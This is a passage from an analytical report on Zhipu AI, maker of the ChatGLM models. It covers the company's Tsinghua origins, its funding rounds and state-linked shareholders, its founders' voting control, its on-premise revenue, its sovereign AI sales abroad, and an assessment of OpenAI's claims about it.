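The licence also became more generous. THUDM's *ChatGLM-6B*, the model's download page, lets researchers use the weights freely and lets companies use them free of charge after filling in a questionnaire. (THUDM was the Tsinghua team's account on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models.) The page for the second generation, THUDM's *ChatGLM2-6B*, advertises a "More Open License" with the same conditions, so the first model probably launched under stricter ones. The developers also learned from the questionnaire which companies were using their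 models, which could be valuable information for a company that sells AI services.

In late 2023 Tang credited ChatGLM-6B with more than 10 million downloads, over 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 600 open-source applications. These figures are probably too high for one model. The most popular project in Tang's own list had 35,471 stars, so the 50,000 must combine several projects. Zeng and colleagues give 10 million as the 2023 download total for a series of models. Downloads can also overstate the number of users, since one developer's software may fetch the same file many times. But even a small fraction of these numbers would have made ChatGLM one of the better-known open models in China.

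### Approval under the 2023 rules

Zhipu could not freely open its chatbot to the public. In July 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published rules for generative AI. TechNode's *Baidu opens Ernie Bot to public after regulatory approval* (2023) describes them as requiring a licence before release, while Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* calls the procedure a filing. In practice, developers waited for official clearance before launching. The rules also required AI services to "adhere to the core values of socialism" and avoid threatening national security, DW reported.

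The regulator cleared eight organisations in the first batch: Baidu, ByteDance, Baichuan, Zhipu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, and SenseTime, MiniMax and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in Shanghai. Zhipu opened its model to the public on 31 August 2023, according to Goh in *China's Baichuan, Zhipu AI launch AI models after receiving approval*. Its chatbot app was called Zhipu Qingyan in Chinese. ChatGLM-6B had already been available for download for more than five months, so the approval mattered mainly for the service Zhipu ran itself.

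The list of early approvals offers little evidence that Zhipu was rewarded for its links to the state. It includes two public research institutes alongside large internet companies and start-ups, including Baichuan, which had existed only since April. The approval does show that the state had power over Zhipu's main consumer product, as it did over its competitors' products.

### One research operation

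The papers from these years show how the university and the company divided the work. They name the authors' employers and the organisations that paid:

| Paper | Institutions, in the order listed | Funding acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 2021 | Tsinghua, BAAI, MIT, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | National Natural Science Foundation of China, BAAI |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2022 | Tsinghua, Zhipu | National Natural Science Foundation of China, Zhipu |

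Zhipu replaced BAAI as a backer between the two papers. Four of the seven people who wrote the first paper, including Tang, also worked on the second and brought the GLM method with them. GLM-130B also relied on BAAI's Wu Dao programme for training data and the remedy from CogView. Tang lists BAAI among the organisations that asked to use the model.

Public money continued to support the research that led to Zhipu's products. Both papers acknowledge the same grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. The size of the grant relative to Zhipu's contribution is unknown, but computing was probably the largest single expense for GLM-130B, and Zhipu paid for it.

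Tsinghua still did most of the scientific work in 2022. The GLM-130B paper lists 18 authors. Only three gave Zhipu as an employer, and one of those three also gave Tsinghua. Two students, Zeng Aohan and Liu Xiao, ran the training. Two other Tsinghua groups helped with the computing systems and with making the model run on cheaper machines. A Zhipu team helped test the model and build a demonstration website.

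Even so, the boundary between Tsinghua and Zhipu was blurred. Zeng, Liu and a third student, Du Zhengxiao, had done part of their work as interns at Zhipu. In its history of the project, the team calls Zhipu "an AI startup" that had given "a generous computing sponsorship", as if it were an outside donor. But Tang, who led the project and signed the paper for Tsinghua, also owned a large part of Zhipu, so he was in effect on both sides of the sponsorship. His students got a cluster that the university had not provided, and his company gained experience of training a large model, which few people in China had at the time.

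It is also unclear who owned the results. In its listing documents, Knowledge Atlas Technology states that "we launched GLM framework" in 2021 and calls it China's first "proprietary" framework of its kind. The 2021 paper does not list Zhipu among its authors' affiliations, and the team had published the code. Zhipu may have acquired rights to GLM later. They could have been part of the intellectual property it bought for 5% of its shares in 2021, but this is a guess. The GLM-130B licence does not clarify ownership, because it identifies the licensor only as the "GLM-130B Model Team".

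Zhipu took the lead in stages. By the spring of 2022, it was providing the computing. In August 2023, Zhipu, not Tsinghua, obtained approval for the chatbot, although a research institution could have done so, as the Chinese Academy of Sciences did for its own model. The research was still shared. NVIDIA's catalogue page *ChatGLM3-6B* describes the third-generation model as a joint release by Zhipu and KEG.

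The June 2024 report on the whole ChatGLM family, by Zeng and colleagues, changed the order of affiliations, listing Zhipu first and Tsinghua second. It credits the work to "Team GLM", whose members are listed alphabetically by first name, without individual affiliations. They include Tang, Li Juanzi, Zhang Peng and the students who had trained GLM-130B. The download pages later moved from the Tsinghua team's THUDM account to zai-org, named after the company's new brand.

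## 2023–2025: private investors, state-linked funds and city governments

Zhipu raised about RMB 8.36 billion in eight funding rounds before it listed. Until August 2024, nearly all of the money came from venture capital funds and technology companies. After that, most came from funds financed by Chinese governments, mainly city and district governments.

### The eight rounds

The figures below come from Zhipu's prospectus and are in millions of yuan. The valuations are for the whole company and include the newly invested money.

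| Round | Date | Raised | Valuation | Largest investors | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | Agreed April 2021 | 20 | 407 | Beijing Chuangxin Zhiyuan | Technology in exchange for shares |
| A | Agreed April 2021 | 152 | 852 | Tongzhi Investments (47), Fortune Capital (40) | Venture capital |
| B1 | Agreed early 2022 | 208 | 2,108 | Legend Capital (125), Qiming (83) | Venture capital |
| B2 | July–August 2023 | 410 | 3,210 | Meituan (300) | Mainly a technology company |
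| B3 | November 2023–January 2024 | 609 | 4,572 | Capital Today (255), Ant (150) | Venture capital and technology companies |
| B4 | August 2024 | 1,229 | 7,229 | Tencent (200), Beijing Shunying (150) | Mainly technology companies and venture capital |
| B5 | November 2024 | 1,359 | 13,359 | Ant (400), Prosperity7 (213), Beijing's AI fund (200) | Mixed |
| B6 | December 2024–May 2025 | 4,377 | 24,377 | A Tianjin district's fund (950) and three other state-linked funds (500 each) | Mainly state-linked |

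Some press reports give a higher total. According to TechNode's *Zhipu secures $1.4 billion strategic investment from Shanghai state funds* (2025), Zhipu had raised more than RMB 10 billion by July 2025. That figure may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid, or sales of existing shares, which bring the company nothing. (The headline also has a misplaced decimal point. The Shanghai investment was RMB 1 billion, or about $140 million.)

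Zhipu's share price rose so quickly that later investors got far fewer shares for their money. Meituan, a food delivery company, paid RMB 300 million in July 2023 for shares that made up 4.27% of Zhipu in December 2025. In December 2024, a fund belonging to Beijing's Haidian district paid RMB 500 million for less than half as many shares.

### Technology companies and a Saudi fund

In October 2023 Zhipu announced that it had raised more than RMB 2.5 billion that year. It named Alibaba, its payments affiliate Ant, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi among its backers. Some of these deals took a long time to complete. The B4 round, which closed in August 2024, included RMB 200 million from Tencent and RMB 150 million from Beijing Shunying, a fund whose management company belongs partly to Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun.

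Alibaba's investment is harder to find in the prospectus. It probably came through Hangzhou Duoxiang Network Technology, which held 1.68% of Zhipu in December 2025. Duoxiang's ultimate owners are four individuals, including Wu Zeming and Jiang Fang, who have both been senior Alibaba executives. Ant's investment vehicle bought about a million shares in late 2023 and transferred exactly half of them to Duoxiang, as one would expect if Ant and Alibaba had agreed to split the purchase.

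Alibaba, Tencent and Ant backed Zhipu even though they develop language models themselves. Zhipu had a commercial reason to keep each of their stakes small. It told prospective shareholders that some business customers avoid buying AI from a technology giant that competes with them or might gain influence over them. Meituan held 4.27%, the largest stake of any technology company, while Ant held 3.99% and Tencent 1.73%.

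Prosperity7, the Saudi fund, paid RMB 213 million (about $30 million) in the B5 round and held 1.23% in December 2025. It belongs to a foreign state, so its stake does not count towards the Chinese state's holdings.

### Adding up the state-linked funds

Ten shareholders clearly count as state-linked funds:

| Fund | Government behind the money | Manager | Paid for new shares (RMB million) | Stake, December 2025 |
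|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haihe Fuxin Youda | Wuqing district, Tianjin | Private | 950 | 3.90% |
| Zhongguancun Science City | Haidian district, Beijing | State | 500 | 2.05% |
| Zhuhai Huafa | Zhuhai | State | 500 | 2.05% |
| Zhihui Linghang | Pudong district, Shanghai | Private | 500 | 2.05% |
| Beijing AI Fund | Beijing | State and private | 400 | 1.98% |
| Social Security Zhongguancun | Central government (social security reserve) | Private | 229 | 1.66% |
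| Hangzhou Chengtou | Hangzhou | State | 350 | 1.44% |
| Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing district, Beijing | State | 300 | 1.23% |
| High-tech Orinno | Chengdu High-tech Zone | State | 300 | 1.23% |
| Junlian Jinfan | Xiamen | Private | 50 | 0.44% |

Together they held 7,257,943 of Zhipu's 40,281,069 shares, or 18.02%. (The rounded percentages add up to 18.03%. Zhipu later split each share into ten, which did not affect anyone's percentage.)

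The ten funds paid RMB 4.08 billion for new shares, 49% of the money Zhipu raised before the listing, and ended up with 18% of the company. They invested late, when shares were expensive. They supplied none of the money in the first five rounds, 8% in B4, 25% in B5 and 83% in B6.

A broader definition of "state-linked" that includes four more shareholders raises the total to 21.2%. The largest of the four, Dachen Chuanghong (2.04%), is a fund with about fifty investors, none of whom supplied more than 30% of its money, but a Hunan provincial agency controls its manager. The other three have names that suggest state links. Shangcheng Linghang (0.41%) is named after a Hangzhou district, Zhaoshang Shuke (0.25%) is named after the state-owned China Merchants group, and the name of a telecommunications fund (0.52%) refers to a state-owned equipment maker in Hubei.

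Other holders cannot be classified. CAS Star, with 1.47%, is a venture firm that grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but Zhipu does not identify the investors in the firm's fund. Huakong Technology Transfer, which may have held its founding stake for Tsinghua, would have had about 3% if it had sold no shares. Counting both would bring the total to nearly 26%. Several investors with less than 1% each are also hard to classify, because Zhipu describes the ownership of only its larger investors.

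Some state money also reaches Zhipu through funds that look private. The prospectus generally names only backers that supplied at least 30% of a fund, so smaller state backers usually go unnamed. One of them is the Baoyue Lake Sci-Tech Innovation Fund of Funds, which belongs to a district of Nantong, a city near Shanghai. Nantong government (2026) lists Zhipu among its investments. A fund of funds invests mainly through other funds, and Baoyue Lake is not one of the direct investors in the eight rounds, so it probably owns part of a fund that owns part of Zhipu. Because the prospectus can leave out such stakes, 18% is better read as a minimum.

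### Hangzhou, March 2025

In March 2025 Zhipu announced investments from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within about three weeks. It announced the Hangzhou investment first, giving a total of more than RMB 1 billion and naming two investors, Hangzhou Chengtou Industrial Fund and Shangcheng Capital.

The prospectus shows a smaller contribution from the city. Hangzhou Chengtou paid RMB 350 million, and Shangcheng Linghang, presumably Shangcheng Capital's vehicle, holds shares worth RMB 100 million at that round's price. The rest of the RMB 1 billion must have come from elsewhere.

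The Hangzhou Chengtou fund got 99.98% of its money from Hangzhou Urban Construction Investment Group, a city-owned company that runs utilities and public transport. The city also controls the fund's manager. Zhipu presented the investment as a way to serve businesses in Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, and in the wider Yangtze delta. Hangzhou was already well known for technology companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, but a Beijing company with local staff could still bring jobs, taxes and help for local firms that wanted to use AI.

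By December 2025 Zhipu had two subsidiaries named after the city and its province, Hangzhou Knowledge Atlas and Zhejiang Knowledge Xinpian. It is unclear whether the investment led to either. The fund's owner could also be a customer, since Zhipu sells models that track bus traffic and find damage to roads and bridges. However, in its account of the financing, Zhipu does not mention a computing centre or a city contract in return for the money.

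### Shanghai, July 2025

On 2 July 2025 Zhipu announced an investment of RMB 1 billion from Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group. Both are state-owned, according to *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (Liu and Jia, 2025). Pudong is the part of Shanghai east of the Huangpu river, and Zhangjiang Group develops its main science park.

Only half of the RMB 1 billion Shanghai investment can be traced. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment from Shanghai State-Backed Firms* reports that the investors had completed a first instalment by the time of the announcement. The prospectus records RMB 500 million from a fund called Zhihui Linghang, paid by the end of May. A partnership controlled by the Pudong government supplied about 80% of the fund's money, and a Zhangjiang subsidiary supplied nearly all of the rest. In December the fund still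 held the same number of shares it had bought in May, so the second RMB 500 million had not reached Zhipu through this fund.

Zhihui Linghang's manager, which put in 0.2%, belongs to a private group controlled by the businessman Zhang Tao. Like most of the funds here, Zhihui Linghang is a limited partnership, in which the manager, called the general partner, runs the fund and normally votes its shares, while the other partners supply the money. The Pudong government therefore does not itself hold 2.05% of the votes, though it could use its contract or its position as the main backer to press the manager.

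Zhangjiang develops science parks, and it probably invested because it wants well-known technology companies as tenants and hopes that smaller firms will follow them. Zhipu had a Shanghai subsidiary, Shanghai Knowledge Huanyu, by December 2025, but as in Hangzhou, it is unclear whether the subsidiary is linked to the deal. No computing centre or public contract can be tied to this investment either.

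### A closer match in Tianjin

The best evidence that a government's investment brought it a local business comes from Tianjin. On 25 October 2024 Zhipu set up Tianjin Knowledge Atlas with a registered capital of RMB 950 million. In December Zhipu completed a share sale for the same amount to Haihe Fuxin Youda, the fund that Wuqing district mainly finances. This was the largest single investment in any of the eight rounds.

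The same thing may have happened in Beijing. Zhipu set up Beijing Knowledge Xingyao in September 2024 with a registered capital of RMB 300 million, the same amount the Daxing district fund paid in December. This could be a coincidence, as RMB 300 million is a round number and the subsidiary's district is not clear from its name. RMB 950 million is much less likely to appear twice by chance, so Zhipu probably promised Wuqing that it would match the district's investment with an equal commitment to a company there.

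Zhipu lists both companies among its principal subsidiaries and says they provide services related to large models. It also had subsidiaries named after Zhuhai and Chengdu, two of the other cities whose funds invested in it. But it had others named after Nanjing, Shenzhen and Huangshi, none of which backs any of the ten funds, so a local subsidiary alone does not show that Zhipu made a deal with that city.

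### The founders' votes

The founders kept control through their written voting agreement, known as a concert party agreement. The parties are Liu Debing, Tang Jie, Li Juanzi, Xu Bin, Zhang Peng, Liu's partnership Beijing Lianpai, and the two vehicles that hold shares for employees, Huihui and Zhideng. Knowledge Atlas Technology reported that they held a combined 33.03% stake before the offering.

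| Shareholder | Stake, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Controlling shareholder group | 33.03% |
| – Huihui and Zhideng, for employees | 16.55% |
| – Liu and Beijing Lianpai | 8.68% |
| – Tang | 6.66% |
| – Li, Xu and Zhang | 1.14% |
| Ten state-linked funds | 18.02% |
| Legend Capital's main fund | 4.63% |
| Meituan | 4.27% |
| Ant | 3.99% |
| Tencent | 1.73% |
| Duoxiang (probably Alibaba) | 1.68% |
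| Prosperity7 | 1.23% |
| All others | 31.42% |

Liu has the most voting power in this group. He votes the employees' shares as well as his own and Lianpai's, which gives him 25.23% of the votes, not counting the other founders' shares. Tang has about a quarter as many votes.

The employee vehicles held 12% of Zhipu in August 2021, when the whole group held 77%. Each new funding round should have diluted the vehicles' stake, but it had grown to 16.55% by December 2025, so Zhipu must have given them many more shares. Without the vehicles, the founders and Lianpai would have had 16.48%, less than the ten state-linked funds. Start-ups normally reward staff with shares, but at Zhipu this also limited the dilution of the chairman's voting power as outside money came in.

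With 33.03%, the group would still have needed about another 17% of the votes from other shareholders to pass an ordinary resolution if everyone had voted. It was also just short of the one-third needed to block a merger or a change to the articles of association, although it would have had enough if holders of only 1% of the shares had not voted.

The state-linked funds were further from control. To pass an ordinary resolution against the founders, all ten would have had to vote together and win about two thirds of the remaining votes. They would have been more useful as allies, since they and the founders together had 51.05% of the votes, enough to pass an ordinary resolution on their own.

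### Special rights and board seats

Besides votes, Zhipu's investors had the right to recover their money ahead of other shareholders if the company was sold or wound up, and to receive compensation if it later issued cheaper shares. They could also inspect company information and, in some cases, nominate directors. They approved the annual budget under which Zhipu spent their money, which gave them more say over its operations than the size of their stakes suggests.

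The investors' strongest right was redemption, which let them make Zhipu buy back their shares in certain circumstances. Zhipu had only RMB 2.55 billion in cash at the end of June 2025, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology, while investors had put in RMB 8.36 billion, so it could not have repaid them all. A large investor could therefore have used a redemption right to pressure the founders, whatever its share of the votes.

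On 27 June 2025 the shareholders agreed to end these rights. The redemption right ended just before Zhipu first applied to list, but would have returned if the application had failed or if Zhipu had not listed within 12 months. The other rights were to end immediately before trading began. State-linked funds therefore had contractual protection when they invested, but lost it along with the other investors when the company went public.

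When Zhipu prepared to list as Knowledge Atlas Technology, it had six directors and three proposed independent directors. The executive directors were Liu, Zhang Peng and Zhang Xiaohan, and the non-executive directors were Li Juanzi, Li Jiaqing and Wang Meng. The proposed independent directors were Yang Qiang, Xie Deren and Tang Ying. Three founders and another executive held four of the nine seats, one short of a majority.

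Legend Capital, a private venture firm, nominated Li Jiaqing. The state has a small indirect connection to this seat because two funds that Legend manages, the social security fund and the Xiamen fund, account for nearly a third of its combined 6.73% stake. The filing does not identify who, if anyone, nominated Wang Meng. Even if a state-linked fund did, that would account for only one of the nine board seats.

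There is no sign of a golden share, a small state holding with special powers like the one in ByteDance's subsidiary. In December 2025 Zhipu owned all of its subsidiaries outright except Beijing Knowledge Huixing, in which Hainan Hezun, an outside company, held 30%. A golden share could exist in a private contract, but it would be difficult to hide because Hong Kong's rules require a company to disclose investors' special rights and end most of them at listing.

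### How much influence the money bought

Judging by votes and board seats, the founders controlled Zhipu. They had nearly twice the votes of the ten state-linked funds and a written agreement to vote together. Nothing in the prospectus suggests that the funds had such an agreement. It describes the pre-listing investors as independent of each other, apart from the exceptions it lists.

The funds' interests also differed. Wuqing wanted Zhipu to commit capital in Wuqing, and money committed there could not go to Pudong or Chengdu. Privately managed funds held about 8 percentage points of the combined 18% stake, and funds with state-controlled managers held another 8. Beijing's AI fund, which has one manager of each kind, held the remaining 2. A central authority could perhaps have made all the funds vote the same way, but only by working through nine local governments, a national pension reserve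 and several private firms.

Zhipu's need for cash strengthens the case for state influence. The company used up RMB 327 million a month in the first half of 2025. State-linked funds put RMB 3.65 billion into the last round, enough for about 11 months at that rate, while private investors put in only about RMB 730 million. If its founder expects to need more money next year, he has good reason to keep local governments happy, even if none of them can outvote him.

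Bank credit may have increased this dependence. Knowledge Atlas Technology disclosed that at the end of October 2025 Zhipu had RMB 8.94 billion in cash, short-term investments and loans banks had committed to make. At the end of June, all its current assets, including unpaid customer bills, totaled RMB 3.74 billion, and it completed no funding round in between. Most of the roughly RMB 5 billion difference was therefore probably bank credit. Zhipu did not name the banks in its summary, but the state controls China's largest ones. If they were the lenders, they had promised Zhipu more than all ten state-linked funds had invested.

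The funds may also have wanted a profit. Chang and Li report in *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO* that Zhipu hired the investment bank CICC on 31 March 2025 to prepare for a listing. An investor who bought that spring could expect to own tradable shares fairly soon. The listing price in January 2026 was about 74% higher than the B6 round price, though Chinese law barred existing shareholders from selling for a year.

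Zhipu's dealings with Wuqing are the clearest case of government money affecting a company decision, namely where to put a subsidiary. There is no comparable evidence that a state-linked fund chose a manager, changed a research project or decided who could use a model.

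## 2023–2025: selling to governments, state enterprises and foreign states

Other public bodies bought Zhipu's models during the period when city funds were buying its shares. Before 2026, Zhipu earned most of its revenue from on-premise deployment, in which the models run on customers' own computers. Governments and state-owned enterprises like this arrangement, but so do many private companies, so on-premise revenue is a poor guide to how much Zhipu sold to the state.

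### What an on-premise customer buys

A cloud customer pays for answers from a model that Zhipu runs. An on-premise customer pays for a project, which typically goes like this:

1. The customer chooses a model and finds servers that can run it. In 2025 Zhipu's smallest models had 1.5 billion parameters, few enough for a single machine, while its flagship, GLM-4.5, had 355 billion.
2. Zhipu's engineers install the model and the software that manages it.
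3. They train the model further on the customer's own material, such as regulations, case files or maintenance records. Zhipu hires outside firms for some of the repetitive work, such as labelling data.
4. They connect the model to the customer's databases and set limits on what each employee can look up.
5. The customer checks the system and formally accepts it. Zhipu sends bills as the work progresses, but it counts the revenue only when the customer accepts the system.
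6. Zhipu maintains the system and repairs faults under warranty. Between 2022 and mid-2025 it set aside roughly 4% of its on-premise revenue for warranty claims.

The price probably covered little hardware. Zhipu's cost of revenue in 2024 was RMB 136.5 million, including RMB 74.3 million to pay service staff and RMB 30.2 million for computing services. Only RMB 3.5 million came under "others", the category most likely to include servers bought for customers. Unless Zhipu arranged server purchases and booked only a commission, its customers must have bought their machines from someone else.

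The main attraction for public institutions is that their data stays on site. Z.AI Co., Ltd.'s *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives three more reasons why large enterprises and public institutions still want this service: they need to manage staff permissions, link the model to existing systems and run it on Chinese chips. The last reason matters most to state bodies, which Beijing has pressed to replace foreign technology.

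The broker KGI (2026) points out that an organisation running a model on its own premises pays a lot for hardware at the start and needs professional engineers to maintain it, but pays nothing per token. That can suit a bank with thousands of employees and its own computer department, while a small firm that asks a few hundred questions a month would do better with the cloud. A locally installed model also keeps working if the supplier raises its prices or goes out of business, although it soon falls behind newer models unless the customer pays for an upgrade.

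### Revenue, margins and large customers

Zhipu's prospectus gives these figures up to the middle of 2025:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-premise revenue (RMB million) | 54.8 | 112.6 | 263.9 | 161.8 |
| Share of all revenue | 95.5% | 90.4% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| On-premise gross margin | 53.6% | 68.2% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Cloud gross margin | 76.1% | 31.0% | 3.4% | −0.4% |
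| Five largest customers' share of revenue | 55.4% | 61.5% | 45.5% | 40.0% |
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 15.4% | 14.7% | 19.0% | 11.0% |

On-premise work earned nearly all of Zhipu's gross profit in 2024, RMB 174.3 million out of RMB 175.9 million, because price competition and computing costs had almost eliminated the margin on cloud sales. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the service, and excludes the far larger cost of developing the models.

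These sales made Zhipu the second-largest supplier in a small market. Frost & Sullivan, the consultancy Zhipu hired for its listing, estimated that institutions in China spent RMB 4.7 billion on large language models in 2024, with 6.6% going to Zhipu and 9.4% to the leader, a Shenzhen-listed company founded in 1999. That description fits the speech-technology company iFlytek.

Zhipu earned 90% of its 2024 on-premise revenue in the second half of the year, probably because many institutions spend annual budgets and want projects finished by December. Full-year on-premise revenue in 2025 was RMB 533.9 million, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom*, so about 70% of it came after June. A weak first half is therefore normal, and it makes sense to compare it only with earlier first halves.

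Some customers also pay late. At the end of June 2026, customers owed Zhipu about RMB 133 million on bills more than six months old, slightly more than its on-premise revenue in the preceding half-year. Cloud customers have to pay in advance or within 60 days, so most of the old debt probably came from on-premise projects. Zhipu does not identify the debtors, and many companies, like Chinese local governments, are often slow to pay suppliers.

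### Hangzhou and the buses

In May 2025 Zhipu won a government contract worth RMB 61.28 million for city projects in Hangzhou, equal to almost a third of its revenue in the first half of that year. It is unclear what the work involves, since "city projects" could mean anything from traffic control to a chatbot for residents' complaints.

Zhipu cannot have recognised much of this money as revenue by the end of June. Its largest customer in that half-year supplied 11.0% of revenue, or about RMB 21 million. If a single body signed the Hangzhou contract, Zhipu had yet to recognise at least two thirds of the price. That fits its practice of recognising revenue only after the customer accepts the work, since a city is unlikely to accept a large system within weeks of ordering it.

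The contract came two months after Hangzhou's city-owned fund invested RMB 350 million in Zhipu, nearly six times the contract's value. A city that owns shares in a supplier and buys from it has a conflict of interest, because each order makes its shares more valuable. Hangzhou may simply have got to know the company as an investor and liked its products. There is no evidence beyond the timing that Zhipu obtained the contract as part of the investment deal.

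A city uses the public transport model described in the prospectus to monitor the flow of buses and estimate in real time when they will arrive. Zhipu does not name the city or give the price in the prospectus summary. Cities could predict bus arrivals long before large language models existed, by combining the vehicles' positions with past journey times. The model may improve on those predictions, but its main benefit could be that staff can ask about the network in ordinary language.

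The model that finds damage to roads and bridges serves the same kind of customer. In both cases, a city wants to make more use of records and images it already collects, and the work has little to do with surveillance or political control. But Zhipu chose both examples for its prospectus, and a company that wants foreign investors will naturally pick uncontroversial work such as buses, so the examples are weak evidence about the rest of its public contracts.

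### How much comes from the state

In its main revenue tables, Zhipu divides revenue by type of deployment and, for on-premise work, by the customer's location, but not by whether the customer is public or private. If a bank and a ministry install the same model in Beijing, Zhipu counts both sales as on-premise revenue in mainland China.

Zhipu's prospectus groups its markets into technology and internet companies, public service, and traditional industries such as finance, manufacturing and energy. Even a separate figure for the public sector might understate Zhipu's sales to the state, because the state owns China's largest banks and most of its big energy companies, which would presumably fall into the third group. Measuring how much Zhipu depends on the state would require a list of customers by name, which Zhipu has good commercial reasons not to publish.

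Tender notices can provide some of the missing information, since Chinese public bodies have to announce many of their purchases. They are good evidence that a contract exists, but adding them up would not give Zhipu's revenue from the public sector. A notice may list the price of a whole project in which Zhipu is only a subcontractor, or the full price of a project that runs for several years. State-owned enterprises can also buy some services without a public tender.

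In the first half of 2025, Zhipu's five largest customers paid it about RMB 76 million, or RMB 15 million each on average. Zhipu counted more than 8,000 institutional customers by then, and the others paid about RMB 114 million, or some RMB 14,000 each. (The 8,000 may include past customers, in which case the average for active ones was higher.) The prospectus summary does not identify the five largest, but if two or three of them were state bodies, the state accounted for a considerable share of Zhipu's sales.

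Customers had less power over Zhipu than investors did. In 2024 its customers paid a total of RMB 312 million, about a seventh of what Zhipu spent on research and development. Losing its largest customer, which brought in about RMB 59 million a year, would have hurt Zhipu far less than losing the Tianjin district that invested RMB 950 million. Public contracts could still be worth more than the revenue they brought in, because a record of serving ministries helps to win later tenders.

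### Sovereign AI abroad

From 2024 Zhipu also sold on-premise systems outside mainland China. Part of this business is sovereign AI, which is AI that a state runs on infrastructure it controls, often adapted to its language and laws. In April 2025 Carol Lin, a Zhipu vice-president, told a technology conference that the company was offering to help governments around the world launch such systems. DealStreetAsia's *Ahead of IPO, Zhipu AI partners Alibaba Cloud for overseas expansion* reports that by then Zhipu had offices in the Middle East, Singapore, Britain and Malaysia, and joint "innovation centers" in several Asian countries.

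Chinese open-weight models offer small and middle-sized states an alternative to training their own large model, which costs more than most governments can justify, or renting an American one, which the supplier can cut off. A government that installs GLM on its own servers can keep citizens' data in the country and adapt the model to Malay or Arabic. But it also inherits whatever Zhipu trained into the model, including any behavior meant to satisfy China's content rules. Further training can change some of this behavior if the government knows to look for it. The government may still need Zhipu for upgrades and repairs.

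Announcements of such projects need careful reading. A memorandum of understanding usually records an intention to cooperate and does not oblige anyone to pay. An innovation centre may be a place to demonstrate products and train local staff. On-premise revenue is better evidence, because Zhipu counts it only after the customer has accepted a system. By this test, the countries linked to Zhipu look very different from one another:

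| Country | Reported activity | On-premise revenue up to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Singapore | Offices; work on national and municipal model platforms in Southeast Asia | RMB 1.1 million in 2024; RMB 17.9 million in the first half of 2025 |
| Indonesia | Innovation centre | None listed separately |
| Vietnam | Innovation centre | None listed separately |
| United Arab Emirates | Content-safety laboratory in Dubai | None listed separately |
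| Saudi Arabia | Offer of AI infrastructure; investment in Zhipu by Prosperity7 | None listed separately |
| Kenya | Offer of AI infrastructure | None listed separately |

Zhipu had therefore delivered something in Malaysia and Singapore, the two countries grouped as "Southeast Asia" in its accounts. The RMB 17.9 million (about $2.5 million) in revenue from the two countries was 11.1% of on-premise revenue and about 9% of all revenue in the first half of 2025. Zhipu's largest customer paid more than that in the same six months, so one or two projects could account for all of the Southeast Asian revenue.

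Some of the buyers may have been private companies. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, quotes the prospectus as describing work on "national and municipal foundation model platforms" in Southeast Asia. This confirms that Zhipu was involved in government projects there, but it doesn't connect the revenue to any particular government. (ChinaTalk attributes the RMB 18 million to the first nine months of 2025. The filing gives it for the first six.)

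All other foreign on-premise sales in that half-year came to RMB 0.9 million. ChinaTalk attributes these sales to customers in the United States, which had restricted exports to Zhipu in January but had not forbidden Americans to buy from it. That leaves little or no on-premise revenue from Indonesia, Vietnam, the Gulf or Africa. Zhipu may have signed contracts there that it had not yet completed, or sold cloud services, whose revenue it did not break down by country. But its cloud sales worldwide, including China, were only RMB 29.1 million, so its foreign government business in mid-2025 was small.

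When the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List over alleged military links, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) called the company's closeness to Beijing double-edged and predicted damage to business confidence and cooperation abroad. In the following six months, Zhipu's on-premise revenue from Southeast Asia was more than 16 times what it had been in all of 2024. The customers may have signed their contracts before the listing, so the increase does not prove that they ignored it, but the listing did not stop them from accepting the finished systems.

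### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said in *Chinese Progress at the Front*, an AI policy newsletter dated 25 June 2025, that Zhipu was offering advice on governing AI, ready-to-use private hardware made with Huawei, and infrastructure for national language models to governments and state-owned firms in Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. OpenAI described the aim as establishing Chinese systems and standards in emerging markets before American or European competitors could.

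OpenAI also wrote in the post that Zhipu had received more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment, held many government procurement contracts and helped to set national technical standards. It added that Zhipu's leaders often met Communist Party officials, including Premier Li Qiang.

OpenAI's figure for state investment in Zhipu is too high. Zhipu raised only about $1.2 billion from all its investors before it listed, and the ten clearly state-linked funds supplied about $570 million of that. OpenAI may have counted money that cities had announced but not paid, or whole funding rounds in which state funds were only some of the investors. OpenAI's broader point about state shareholders was correct.

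The other ties vary in significance. OpenAI did not give the number or value of the procurement contracts. Companies in many countries help write technical standards, partly so that the standards suit their own products. Meetings with the premier show that officials considered Zhipu important. Officials could also have used the meetings to give instructions, but OpenAI offered no evidence that they did.

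The post was less specific about what Zhipu had delivered abroad. OpenAI mentioned initiatives with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, four named countries and an unidentified country in China's Belt and Road overseas infrastructure programme, but did not name a contract, a price or a working system. It also said Zhipu was "underwriting projects with Gulf capital", citing Prosperity7's part in a $400 million funding round. But Prosperity7 bought shares in Zhipu, which is different from funding a project.

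News reports then made the claims sound stronger. OpenAI had written that Zhipu was "offering" infrastructure to these governments. In *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI* (2025), Reuters reported that Zhipu had made progress in "securing government contracts" and "provides" its systems to governments and state-owned firms in five countries. Reuters also called Zhipu "backed by the Chinese Communist Party", which goes further than OpenAI's reference to strong links with the government and state-owned entities. The prospectus, published six months later, lists no on-premise revenue from Kenya or the Gulf, though readers of the news could easily have concluded that Zhipu was already running national AI systems there.

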